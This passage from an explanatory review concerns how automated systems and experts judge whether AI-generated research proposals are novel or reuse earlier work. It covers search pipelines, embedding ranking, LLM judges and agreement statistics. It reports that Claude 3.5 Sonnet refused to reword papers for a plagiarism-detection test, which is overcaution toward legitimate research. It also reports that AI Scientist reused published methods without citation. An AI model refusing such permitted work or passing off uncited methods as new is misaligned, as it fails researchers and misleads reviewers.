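The study also did not measure how much the search itself contributed, because no second group of experts scored the same documents on the same scale without being told to presume copying. The missed match in the uncertainty proposal shows that this instruction can help, but we don't know how many of the 12 matches ordinary reviewers would have found.

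### Would human proposals have done better?

The experts examined no human proposals, so the study cannot show that AI systems reuse published methods more often than people do. After a reviewer objected to this, Gupta and Pruthi looked for a human comparison in PeerRead, a collection of peer reviews of human-written papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, pick out reviewers' concerns about copying. They then scored these on the same scale.

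| Conference | Human papers | Share with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | 499 | 1.8% |
| ICLR 2017 | 349 | 6.3% |
| ACL 2017 | 123 | 0.8% |
| CoNLL 2016 | 19 | 5.3% |

The figures combine to about 33 of 990 papers, or 3.3%. That is far below 24%, but the two rates were measured differently. Pruthi acknowledges in *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond* that the experts in the study looked only at AI-generated research, and that the figures for human papers rely on signs of plagiarism in ordinary peer reviews. Conference reviewers are not told to presume copying. If experts overlook reuse unless they search for it, as Gupta and Pruthi argue, then these reviews must also understate reuse in human papers.

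The human papers were also finished work that their authors had decided to submit, while most of the AI documents were untested proposals. A fairer test would mix human and AI proposals on the same topics, hide who wrote them, and tell the experts to look for a source for each one. The 49 human proposals that Si and colleagues collected would have suited this test. If experts found sources for 20% of the human proposals, the AI rate of 24% would be unremarkable, but if they found them for 3%, most of the AI matches would need an explanation specific to AI.

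Gupta and Pruthi add that their findings would matter even if people reused prior work just as often, because models make reused work so easy to produce that conferences could receive more submissions than they can review. This argument concerns the number of submissions, so it doesn't need a human control group. Someone deciding whether to pursue a particular proposal doesn't need the comparison either, since a match with an earlier paper is a problem whoever wrote the proposal.

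### The reply from Sakana AI and evidence on newer models

The team behind AI Scientist rejected the accusation of plagiarism. According to Playtech, which draws on a feature in *Nature*, the team argued that the system had produced different hypotheses and applications even where the methods were similar. It considered the missing citations no worse than the omissions of human authors. By this reasoning, applying a known method in a new way is a contribution. Some definitions of novelty allow this, but a scale that compares only methods does not record it.

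In January 2025, two researchers in India told Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher in South Korea, that a paper by AI Scientist resembled his earlier work. Park saw a strong similarity between the methods but did not think it amounted to plagiarism.

It is less clear whether newer models reuse published methods as often. Zhong and colleagues also used their measure of overlap to compare proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026, with the most similar papers from 2025 and earlier. They did the same for human papers from 2026, which overlapped with the earlier literature more than the AI proposals did. The difference was largest for approaches and research plans, and much smaller for problems and motivations.

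The lower overlap does not necessarily contradict the expert study, because the two measure different things. Researchers often build on a known approach and cite it, which counts as overlap but not as disguised reuse. The language model that judges the overlap may also recognise an approach more easily under its usual name than under an invented one. An average also doesn't show how many proposals are complete copies. If ten of 100 proposals copy everything and the rest copy nothing, their average overlap is 10%, which is lower than the 20% average for 100 papers that each take a fifth of their content from earlier work. Zhong and colleagues caution that the lower overlap does not make the AI proposals more original than the published papers.

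*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites Gupta and Pruthi's findings as a reason to check AI claims carefully, but follows Si and colleagues in using novelty ratings for its own expert evaluation.

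## Searching for the prior work

An automated check has to find the closest earlier paper without a specialist who remembers it. Most systems work in stages, collecting many papers with fast methods and then narrowing them down with slower ones. The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2025, is a good example because its designers also tested it with some of the stages removed.

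### From an idea to ten papers

The Idea Novelty Checker begins with a keyword search. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes queries based on the idea's keywords and on possible titles for a paper about it. The program sends these queries to Semantic Scholar and pools the results. Keyword search works well when two texts share unusual words, but a query for "resonance graph" can miss a relevant paper that uses the term "weighted adjacency matrix".

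The program also runs a passage search, which uses the whole idea as the query and compares it with passages of about 500 words from inside papers. This search can find a method that a paper describes in its body but not in its abstract. If the user supplies the papers that inspired the idea, the program adds papers that Semantic Scholar recommends as similar to them.

The next stage uses embeddings to sort what the program has collected. One can picture an embedding's list of numbers as an arrow, or vector, and texts with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

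cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose an idea has the vector (3, 4), paper A has (4, 3) and paper B has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The idea's cosine similarity to paper A is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, and its similarity to paper B is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0. An embedding search therefore ranks paper A first, even if it shares no words with the idea.

A program can also use embeddings to search a whole library, because it can calculate the papers' vectors in advance. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, calculated vectors of 1,024 numbers each for 25 million abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, and 2.6 million from arXiv, a free repository of research papers. The Idea Novelty Checker uses embeddings only to select the 100 closest of the papers it already has.

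A small distance does not prove that an idea is old, and what counts as small depends on the field. Wang, Cui and colleagues tested a novelty score based on the average distance to the five nearest earlier abstracts. Within machine learning, a recent acclaimed paper scored as more novel than a famous older one 86% of the time. When they compared recent medical papers with older machine-learning papers, the recent paper scored higher only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. Medical abstracts evidently lie closer together, so no single cutoff suits both fields.

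In the last stage of the search, GPT-4o reranks the 100 papers by how well they match the idea's application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match all four come first, followed by those that match the domain and purpose, and then those that share only a purpose, a mechanism or an evaluation method. The top ten go to the model that judges whether the idea is new.

### How much the reranking helps

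Shahid and colleagues tested the search on 58 ideas that the checker should reject. They had labelled 13 of these "not novel" themselves and taken the other 45 from published papers on language technology. They used the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for the verdict each time.

| Version of the search | Ideas correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Complete, with reranking by facets | 89.7% |
| Reranking by general relevance instead | 13.8% |
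| Embedding filter without reranking | 10.3% |
| Passage search alone | 8.6% |
| Keyword search alone | 5.2% |

Reranking by facets appears to make almost all the difference, but another result from the same test makes this hard to explain. The complete version and the one that reranked by general relevance shared eight of their ten papers on average, in nearly the same order. The other two papers would have to account for the rise from eight correct rejections to 52. That is possible, since a single paper can show that an idea is old, but the decisive paper would have to be among those two for most of the ideas. Counting how often each version retrieved a decisive paper would show whether it was.

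The test also contained no new ideas, so a checker that rejected every idea would have scored 100%. The large gain from facets could partly come from rejecting more ideas.

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of about 13% in agreement with experts, comes from a test that excluded the search. The experts had labelled the test ideas by comparing each with ten fixed papers, so Shahid and colleagues gave every system those same ten papers and compared only the instructions and examples that the systems give the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The Idea Novelty Checker reached 0.59, about 13% higher than the 0.52 that the novelty check by Si and colleagues reached with the same model.

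There were only 32 test ideas, so the accuracies of 81% and 78% correspond to 26 and 25 correct verdicts, a gain of one idea. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the checker also had an advantage, because the people who labelled the test ideas had written the examples it learned from.

### A test with 480 reworded papers

Gupta and Pruthi tested search and judgment on ideas whose source was known. They took 40 papers on each of 12 topics and had GPT-4o rewrite every title and abstract as a research proposal, with new terminology meant to fool an expert. They chose GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the task. They then tested whether both models could detect the copies under three conditions.

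| What the model could use | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper, supplied with the proposal | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Its own searches of Semantic Scholar | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Only its memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

In the search condition, the model wrote queries for up to five rounds, collected up to 50 papers and compared the proposal with them. GPT-4o did better from memory, possibly only because it had written the disguised versions itself.

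The poor results from memory matter because some systems start by checking novelty this way. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Google's AI co-scientist first reviews hypotheses from the model's memory and discards those it considers already known. It then does a full review with a web search, which can still reject an old idea that passed the first review. Newer models may also remember more papers than the two models in this test.

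Gupta and Pruthi also submitted 36 of the reworded proposals to two other tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, and neither detected any of them. Turnitin is a commercial service that compares texts, so it has little to match once a model has changed the wording. OpenScholar is a research tool that searches 237 million passages from 45 million open-access papers. Its failure is more surprising because it uses embeddings as well as keywords.

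OpenScholar's poor results may be partly due to how the researchers queried it. When they tested it on the real AI documents with confirmed sources, they entered the title, problem statement, motivation and method, including all the invented terminology. OpenScholar listed the right source for only one document, and Turnitin found none. Yet the researchers recommended OpenScholar to the study's human experts as sometimes quite useful, and told them to enter a summary of the proposed method instead. Nobody compared the two kinds of query directly.

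### How often the search found the source

Because a check has to find the source before it can recognise it, the chance of detection is a product:

chance of detection = chance of finding the source × chance of recognising it once found

The condition in which the models received the source gives an estimate of the second factor. Dividing the detection rate by this estimate gives the first factor, which is about 77% for GPT-4o (0.685 / 0.890) and about 58% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.513 / 0.888).

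This assumes that a model recognises a source it finds as often as one it is given, which may be wrong in either direction. Sources that are easy to find probably share more vocabulary with the proposal and so are easier to recognise. If the models recognised every source they found, the searches found only 69% and 51% of the sources. But a model may overlook the right paper among several similar ones, in which case the searches found more than 77% and 58%. If a detection also counted when the model named the wrong paper as the source, the searches may have found fewer than 69% and 51%.

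Under the original assumption, both models missed more copies in the search than in the comparison. A perfect judge would have raised Claude's detection rate from 51% to 58%, while a perfect search would have raised it to 89%. Gupta and Pruthi also conclude that the search is the bottleneck.

### Why real proposals are harder to trace

The reworded papers were easier to trace than most real cases would be. Gupta and Pruthi chose them from papers that Semantic Scholar had returned for the same topics, so every source was in the index. Each proposal also had only one source.

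The rewording also sometimes left obvious clues. In one case, GPT-4o turned a paper on LongRecipe, a method for training language models to handle longer texts, into a proposal called "Contextual Horizons". It renamed all three components but kept the claims that the method needs only 30% of the target text length and cuts computing by 85%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the identical figures. A new proposal rarely contains such clues because it has no results yet.

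The filter in Si and colleagues' system uses the same kind of search as this test but allows more searching, up to ten rounds and 100 papers. It still removed only about 1% of the proposals, and seven of the 36 fresh proposals that passed had confirmed sources.

These figures suggest that the filter catches at most roughly 5% of proposals that have an earlier source. Out of 1,000 proposals, it removes ten and passes 990. If seven in 36 of those 990 have an earlier source, it misses about 190. Even if all ten removals were correct, it caught only ten out of about 200. The estimate is uncertain because 36 is a small sample and some of the seven combine several papers in a way that lenient definitions would call new. But 5% is so far below 51% that the test with reworded papers is probably a poor guide to how well this filter works on real proposals.

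### Where searches lose the paper

Even a long search can miss prior work that uses different vocabulary. One of the AI Scientist papers, "DualDiff", concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It combines the outputs of two such models, using a gating mechanism to weight them. Gupta and Pruthi traced this design to the earlier paper by Byeongjun Park and colleagues, which has the same gating mechanism and a closely related training rule. Park's paper calls the rule a "diffusion prior loss", and "DualDiff" calls its version a "diversity loss". AI Scientist had run 20 rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar without finding Park's paper.

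Work in other fields is also hard to find because each field has its own names for common techniques. The Idea Novelty Checker can add to the problem by ranking papers with the same domain and purpose above those that share only a mechanism, so a paper that used the same method in another field may not reach the top ten. This is less of a fault if a new application counts as a new idea, as it does under Shahid and colleagues' definition.

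A search with English keywords will miss a paper in another language unless the index also has an English title or abstract for it. Some embedding models, including the one Wang, Cui and colleagues used, can place texts in several languages in the same space. But the tests described here used mostly English-language literature, so they provide almost no evidence of how well this works for novelty checks.

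Some papers are missing from the index. OpenScholar covers only open-access papers, and other services may have only the abstract of a paywalled paper to search. Wang, Cui and colleagues downloaded 36 million PubMed records but could use only the 25 million that had both a title and an abstract, so almost a third of the records were excluded before the first search.

A search can also miss new papers. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers submitted 284,162 papers to arXiv in 2025, so an index one month out of date would lack almost 24,000 of them. No search of published literature can find a paper still under confidential review or an experiment that another group is running. Such work does not yet make an idea old, but it may do so before the experiments testing that idea are finished.

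In an open search, the chance of detection therefore has a third factor, the chance that the index contains the source, which better queries cannot increase. If an index covers 80% of the relevant literature and the other two factors equal GPT-4o's estimates, the check detects 0.80 × 0.77 × 0.89, or about 55%, of old ideas.

### Ideas with more than one source

An idea that draws on several papers is even harder to trace, because each source resembles only part of it. Suppose a checker must find three papers to recognise the reuse and has a 77% chance of finding each. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the checker finds all three only 46% of the time.

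In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make embedding search better at matching ideas. They had GPT-4o-mini summarise published papers as short statements and write variants of each idea. They then trained embedding models to place each variant close to its original and far from unrelated ideas. The table shows how often one of these models, BGE, returned the original among its first five results when searching about 32,000 papers on language technology.

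| Variant of the idea | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Reduced to a part | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Extended or combined with another idea | 34.0% | 40.8% |

Simple rewording hardly affected the search even before training. This contrasts with the 58% and 77% estimated from Gupta and Pruthi's test. However, Liu, Yang and colleagues searched a far smaller collection of short summaries, and their variants were not designed to fool an expert. Ideas with added or combined elements remained hard to trace, and training raised the success rate by only about seven percentage points. It is debatable whether such an idea still counts as old, but a judge can consider this only if the search finds the original.

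Training the same model on pairs of papers that cite each other lowered its overall success rate from 53% with no training to 48%, whereas training it on idea variants raised the rate to 58%. A paper and its references usually share a topic, but researchers publish the new paper because its idea is different. Training on citations therefore teaches the model to find related work, while a novelty check needs to find papers with the same idea.

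Better search also improved the final verdicts. On 100 ideas in language technology, half of them old, the same judge was right 61% of the time with the untrained search and 75% with the trained one. On marketing ideas, accuracy improved by less than two percentage points.

### The PAN competition of 2026

The largest recent test of searches for several sources comes from PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. In the 2025 plagiarism task, teams received every copy together with its source, so they did not have to search (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). The organisers brought the search back in 2026 to make the task more realistic. They also meant the new task to cover passages that merge several sources and sources that a model spreads over several passages (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026).

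*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition to find the sources of AI-written papers. The organisers had four language models write 200 papers, each by merging two to four existing ones, and teams searched for the sources among 100,000 articles. The organisers ranked the teams by a score that rewards placing the most important sources near the top, and also reported recall, the share of the true sources that a search returns.

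| Search method | Recall in first 10 results | Recall in first 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| Standard keyword ranking (BM25) | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings of whole documents | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% |

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It did better than embeddings of whole documents, probably because rewording often leaves technical terms unchanged and a long paper contains many of them. Matching documents by the numbers in them did poorly, even though the organisers had noticed that models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase.

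The winning team used every sentence of a suspicious paper as a separate query, ran it through both a keyword search and an embedding search, and combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages or the whole document, probably because a sentence tends to draw on only one of the document's sources. This supports checking each part of a proposal separately, though nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to short proposals.

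The high recall depends partly on how the organisers chose the papers. They used language models to select papers whose sources were still traceable but not obvious. They also created 543 papers without this selection by giving a model three sources at once. The winning team had not submitted its code, so the organisers couldn't run its method on this second set. The best recall among the other teams was 79.7% in the first ten results and 92.5% in the first 100. The second set also had more papers on which every method failed, although the organisers caution that the model may have ignored some of its sources.

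Checking the novelty of a proposal is usually harder. The PAN papers were full articles with plenty of technical vocabulary, and their sources were certain to be in a collection of 100,000. A proposal is much shorter, and its source could be any of hundreds of millions of papers or missing from the index. The results show that a good search can trace merged sources under favourable conditions, but even then success depends heavily on the method.

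### How much literature-search agents find

The newest systems use an agent, a language model that decides what to search for next, which references to follow and when to stop. Pan and colleagues tested such systems on 1,111 computer science questions, each with five to 200 relevant papers. The best agent, the group's own PaperScout, returned 31.2% of the relevant papers in its first 100 results. A single search combining keywords and embeddings returned 21.2%. Google Scholar returned 8.2% and Semantic Scholar 7.3% when given the question as written.

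General-purpose models did better on a smaller set of 100 questions whose answers researchers had checked by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 64.8% of the relevant papers, compared with 41.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol searched or followed references 64 times per question, about twice as often as Gemini, and used shorter queries with more varied keywords. These figures can't be compared directly with PaperScout's 31.2%, because the questions differed and the scoring counted every paper a model returned, not just the first 100.

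GPT-5.6 Sol also collected about 1,100 candidate papers per question. A novelty checker that passes ten papers to its judge needs the right one near the top, so it would benefit from this recall only if the reranking were equally good.

Questions that excluded a topic caused particular trouble. For a question about remote but not local replication of data, PaperScout and two other agents found none of the eight relevant papers because they searched for the excluded topic. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 40.5% on questions with restrictions of this kind and 81.7% on questions about a particular task or dataset. This matters for novelty checks because the new part of an idea is often an exclusion, such as training a model without labelled data.

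*TaxoBench* (2026) reports even lower recall for seven research agents, measured against the papers that experts had cited. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of those papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%, but these agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, so more of what they returned was irrelevant.

A novelty check can catch more than 30% of old ideas even if its search has a recall of 30%. These tests measure how many of all the relevant papers a search finds, whereas a check needs only one that anticipates the idea. If five papers do so and a search has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it finds at least one of them 83% of the time. If only one paper anticipates the idea, the chance remains 30%. In practice, a search that misses one paper because of its unfamiliar vocabulary tends to miss others that share it, so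 83% is optimistic. Low recall is therefore less of a problem for well-known ideas than for an idea that appeared once, in a paper that few people have read.

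## Deciding whether an overlap makes an idea old

Once a search has found the closest earlier paper, someone has to decide whether that paper contains the idea. A proposal is clearly old if it repeats an earlier method step by step, even under a new name, and clearly new if it shares only a topic with earlier work. Disputes arise when the earlier paper contains part of the idea.

For such cases, Liu and colleagues instruct the model that gives their check's final verdict to call an idea old if one earlier paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. An existing core contribution makes the idea old even if everything around it is new, but an existing side contribution does not. Shahid and colleagues use a more generous rule, under which an idea is new if any one of its purpose, mechanism, evaluation method or field of application is new. The same pair of texts can get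 opposite verdicts under the two rules.

### Five kinds of overlap

Suppose an earlier paper estimates how much to trust a chatbot by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Five later proposals each overlap with that paper in a different way.

One proposal applies the method to a model that describes X-ray images. Under Shahid and colleagues' rule, this is new because it applies the method in a new field. On Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, it is "somewhat novel", the middle rating. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the verdict depends on whether trust in an X-ray description is the same core problem as trust in a chatbot's answer. It helps to ask how much work it takes to adapt the method. If a program can compare the descriptions exactly as it compares chatbot answers, the only open question is whether the method works as well on X-rays. If two descriptions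 can use similar words and still point to different diseases, someone has to invent another way to compare them, and that part may be new.

Another proposal combines the repeated questions with a known technique for splitting a hard question into simpler ones. If no earlier paper combines the two, the idea is new under both rules. A reviewer in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a proposal that joined two well-studied techniques, calling it "reasonably novel" if nobody had joined them before. Neither rule tests whether a combination is obvious, so a reader who wants to exclude obvious combinations needs a separate criterion. This matters particularly for AI proposals, because models combine existing approaches far more often than human researchers do.

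A larger proposal has four contributions: the method of repeated questions, a new dataset, a new way to train the chatbot and a new theory of why chatbots contradict themselves. Only the first is old, so the proposal can still count as new. Liu and colleagues built 100 similar test proposals by adding the core contribution of an earlier paper to an idea they assumed to be new, and they treat "new" as the correct verdict on all of them. Conferences also accept some papers despite an old contribution. Liu and colleagues collected papers submitted to ICLR in which a reviewer had apparently objected that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. Of the 158 papers with a known decision, the conference accepted 62. The verdict changes if the other contributions depend on the old one. If the dataset exists only to test the repeated questions and the training only to improve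 them, little of the proposal is new. The author and a reader may well disagree about which contribution is the core.

A proposal may also justify an existing method differently. Suppose the earlier paper derives the comparison of answers from statistics and the proposal derives it from an analogy with sound waves. The two programs still do the same thing, so running the second one teaches nobody anything new. Liu and colleagues count such an idea as old. Some of the reworded papers in their tests give the method another motivation or theoretical starting point, and the correct verdict stays the same. Under Shahid and colleagues' rule, however, a sufficiently different motivation might count as a new purpose. Another exception is a proposal that sets out to prove that comparing answers gives accurate probabilities, because the proof would be a new result about an old method.

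The last proposal is for a stronger version of a known result, such as the same accuracy with three answers instead of twenty. Under Liu and colleagues' instructions, an earlier performance result covers a new claim if it is at least as good on the same test, so a weaker earlier result leaves the claim open. For measurements, such as how often a chatbot contradicts itself, an earlier figure from another setting does not make a new measurement old, even if that figure is larger. Proposals are harder to judge because the stronger result does not exist yet. If the method is unchanged, the only new part is the hope that it will do better. If the proposal includes a change that should reduce the number of answers, a reader can look for that change in earlier work.

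### How far people agree

To measure how consistently their reviewers judged proposals, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of measure gave 66.0% for papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues think proposals are harder to judge because they have no results. The 56.1% figure covers review scores in general, so it does not measure agreement on novelty alone.

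Peer reviews that do ask about novelty also vary widely. To build their benchmark, Schopf and Färber started with 6,410 ICLR papers and removed every paper whose novelty scores differed by more than one point. That left 3,535 papers, a cut of 45%. Some papers may have been removed even though their reviewers agreed, because the filter also compared technical novelty scores with empirical novelty scores.

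Liu and colleagues tested agreement on narrower questions. Two annotators with graduate training in the field each independently read the same 100 cases in which a language model had found an apparent novelty dispute in a review.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reviewer really disputing the paper's novelty by pointing to earlier work? | 81 of 100 | 0.62 |
| Is the listed earlier paper the one the reviewer meant? | 73 of 100 | 0.47 |
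| What kind of dispute is it? | 52 of 100 | 0.40 |

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first question, chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.62. For the question about the kind of dispute, chance agreement was about 20% because there were five possible answers, so 52% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

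These figures measure how far the annotators agreed on what a reviewer meant, not on whether the reviewer was right. The question closest to a novelty verdict was about the kind of dispute, with answers that included a duplicate, a substantial overlap, a minor step beyond earlier work and an objection only to how the authors had framed their claim. The annotators agreed so little on this that Liu and colleagues dropped the question. A third annotator settled disagreements on the other two questions. The majority judged 59 of the 100 disputes to be genuine, so the language model had misread many of the reviews, and the count of 62 accepted papers above is only a rough guide.

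### How language models judge novelty

Many automated checks leave the decision to an LLM judge, a language model that scores an idea or compares it with earlier papers. Early LLM judges did badly. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper*, tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on papers that experts had given different novelty scores, and it gave every paper the highest score.

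Si and colleagues tested five LLM judges on proposals that their reviewers had ranked in the top or bottom quarter. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, classified 53.3% correctly, and the worst, the automated reviewer from AI Scientist, scored 43.3%. All five percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas, in which 53.3% would be 32 correct answers, so the best judge can't be distinguished from guessing. The reviewers' agreement with each other was hardly better, at 56.1%, and an LLM judge can't match their scores closely if those scores are so unstable.

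Schopf and Färber tried to reduce this problem by keeping only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from 2022 and 2023 ICLR papers. For each idea, the model receives a summary, about 25 titles and abstracts from the paper's references, and the five-point scale. It has to give a score and a reason. Schopf and Färber tested seven models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

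They report an F1 value for each of the five scores. F1 is high only if the model gives the score to most of the ideas that should get it and to few others. GPT-5 had the highest average F1.

| Reviewers' score | Share of the 277 test ideas | F1 of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, not novel | 5.4% | 0.0 |
| 2, marginally novel | 21.7% | 16.7 |
| 3, somewhat novel | 31.4% | 32.2 |
| 4, novel | 29.2% | 37.3 |
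| 5, highly novel | 12.3% | 0.0 |
| Average | 20.0% | 17.2 |

A program that assigned the five scores at random, each as often as it occurs in the test, would get an F1 close to the share in the middle column and an average of about 20, so even the best model did slightly worse than random guessing. None of the seven models correctly identified any idea as not novel, which is the verdict a novelty check most needs to get right. Schopf and Färber point out that the models' scores were off by only about one point on average, but a program that always answered "3" would be off by 0.86 points, less than GPT-5's 0.93.

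The models' reasons looked much better than their scores. According to GPT-4.1, which compared the texts, GPT-5 covered about 90% of the known elements the reviewers had mentioned and 86% of the new ones. Fewer than 1% of its points had no basis in the material. Its coverage was high partly because it listed so much. For every known element the reviewers named, it named another 1.2 that were also in the supplied papers. A long list will include most of what a reviewer thought important, but the score depends on how much weight each item deserves.

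### What reviewers' novelty scores measure

The low scores on RINoBench may be due as much to the reviewers' ratings as to the models. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined novelty ratings from the same two ICLR conferences. From the papers on which the reviewers agreed, they took the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for each of the two kinds of novelty on the review form. They tested whether automated systems could reproduce these ratings.

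Only one, RAG-Novelty, did well. It has a language model rate a paper after retrieving similar ones, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai gave the system search results for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so it had evidently reached its ratings without using the earlier work. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers.

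The likely explanation is that RAG-Novelty recognised good papers. High or low ratings for technical novelty matched the conference's decisions to accept or reject papers in 93.5% of cases, and ratings for empirical novelty matched them in 97.0%. A system can therefore agree closely with reviewers on novelty without checking any prior work. Si and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, writing that LLM judges might become more consistent than people by relying on irrelevant features.

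This also makes poor results on RINoBench harder to interpret. The reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, while the models received only a summary of the idea. A model that compared the idea correctly with earlier work could still fail to predict a score that partly reflected the quality of the experiments.

### Research questions by authors and by models

Sinhahajari and colleagues used direct comparisons instead of old review scores. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from published papers. Six models each wrote five alternatives to every question, and two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged how original and non-obvious all the questions were. In 50 cases, two experts who did not know where the questions came from compared the paper's question with the best of the five that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote.

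| Who judged non-obviousness | GPT-5.5's question better | Authors' question better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and the two LLM judges agreed with each other in 52%, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed in only 22% to 40%. Gemini also wrote the reconstructed versions of the authors' questions. Any bias towards its own wording should have helped the authors, so it can't explain why Gemini preferred GPT-5.5.

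However, the scoring gave GPT-5.5 an advantage. A judge counted as preferring the model if any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' single question. If all six questions were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, one of the model's five would score highest 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% may therefore mean that it rated the two sources about equally. That still differs from the experts, who mostly preferred the authors' question, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

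The LLM judges' verdicts are also a weak basis for discarding ideas because they changed with how the questions were presented. Both judges rated GPT-5.5 above the authors for non-obviousness in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, but in 49.1% when they scored the same questions side by side.

The experts had found many of GPT-5.5's questions too narrow, so Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLM judges which questions stayed closer to a single source. The judges found the authors' questions broader in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. These judgments matched Expert 1's choices up to 76% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges had overlooked narrowness when they scored novelty. But a judge that always picked the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%, slightly more often than the narrowness judgments did.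 The judgments therefore reflect the experts' overall preference for the authors' questions, but they don't show which question an expert would prefer in a particular case.

Narrowness is only part of the problem. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt, Gemini wrote questions that it rated as broad as the authors', but the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases. Gemini also rated its broader questions as less original than its earlier, narrower ones.

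Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on whole ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had compared generated ideas with earlier papers and judged every contribution in 400 of the ideas to be new. Annotators then checked 45 of these 400 ideas and judged 17 to be already done. The sample deliberately included doubtful cases, and after correcting for this, Liu and colleagues estimate that people would confirm about 60% of the 400 as new. Part of the difference arose because the annotators saw the 20 closest papers and Claude saw only eight. Only one person checked each idea, so some of the 17 verdicts may be open to dispute.

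### Taste or unclear criteria

These disagreements may mean that novelty is partly a matter of taste. Si and colleagues gave their reviewers a written definition for each score, and the reviewers still hardly agreed on which ideas were good. The two experts in the RQ-Bench study compared the same questions on a single criterion, with the same scoring guide, and reached different results in 40% of cases. If taste is the cause, many ideas have no correct verdict for a model to learn. A model trained on average scores would learn an average preference, which might suit nobody. Automated tools could still find the closest papers and list what they share with the proposal, but the person who will spend months on the idea should decide whether the remaining difference is enough.

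People may instead disagree because they are answering different questions. Wu and colleagues distinguish new theories, new methods and new results, and note that earlier research mostly measured how new a paper was without separating these types. A reviewer who looks for a new method and one who looks for a new result can disagree about the same paper and both be right. If this is why people disagree, a more precise rule should lead them to agree more often, and researchers could then test a model against verdicts reached under that rule. A small test by Shahid and colleagues gives this some support. Their checker agreed reasonably well with experts after receiving examples labelled under a fixed definition.

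Even a precise rule depends on choices that someone has to make. Liu and colleagues' novelty score gives a new problem a weight of 0.4 and a new method a weight of 0.2. If a proposal claims one of each and earlier work fully covers the method but not the problem, it scores 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If earlier work fully covers the problem but not the method, it scores 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. With equal weights, it would score 0.5 in both cases. Liu and colleagues say that the weights reflect assumptions about AI research and may need to change for other fields.

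Each reading probably holds for a different part of the decision. A research group can agree in advance on whether a new field of application counts, whether an untried combination is enough, and how much stronger a result has to be. It is harder to write a rule for deciding which of a proposal's four contributions is its core, and the readers' interests will still affect that choice.

Reviewers sometimes disagree simply because they know different papers. To separate this cause from taste and unclear criteria, several experts would have to judge the same proposals using the same earlier papers and written rule. The annotators who checked the 45 ideas had a fixed set of papers and a written rule, but only one person checked each idea, so agreement could not be measured.

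### Tests that need no human verdict

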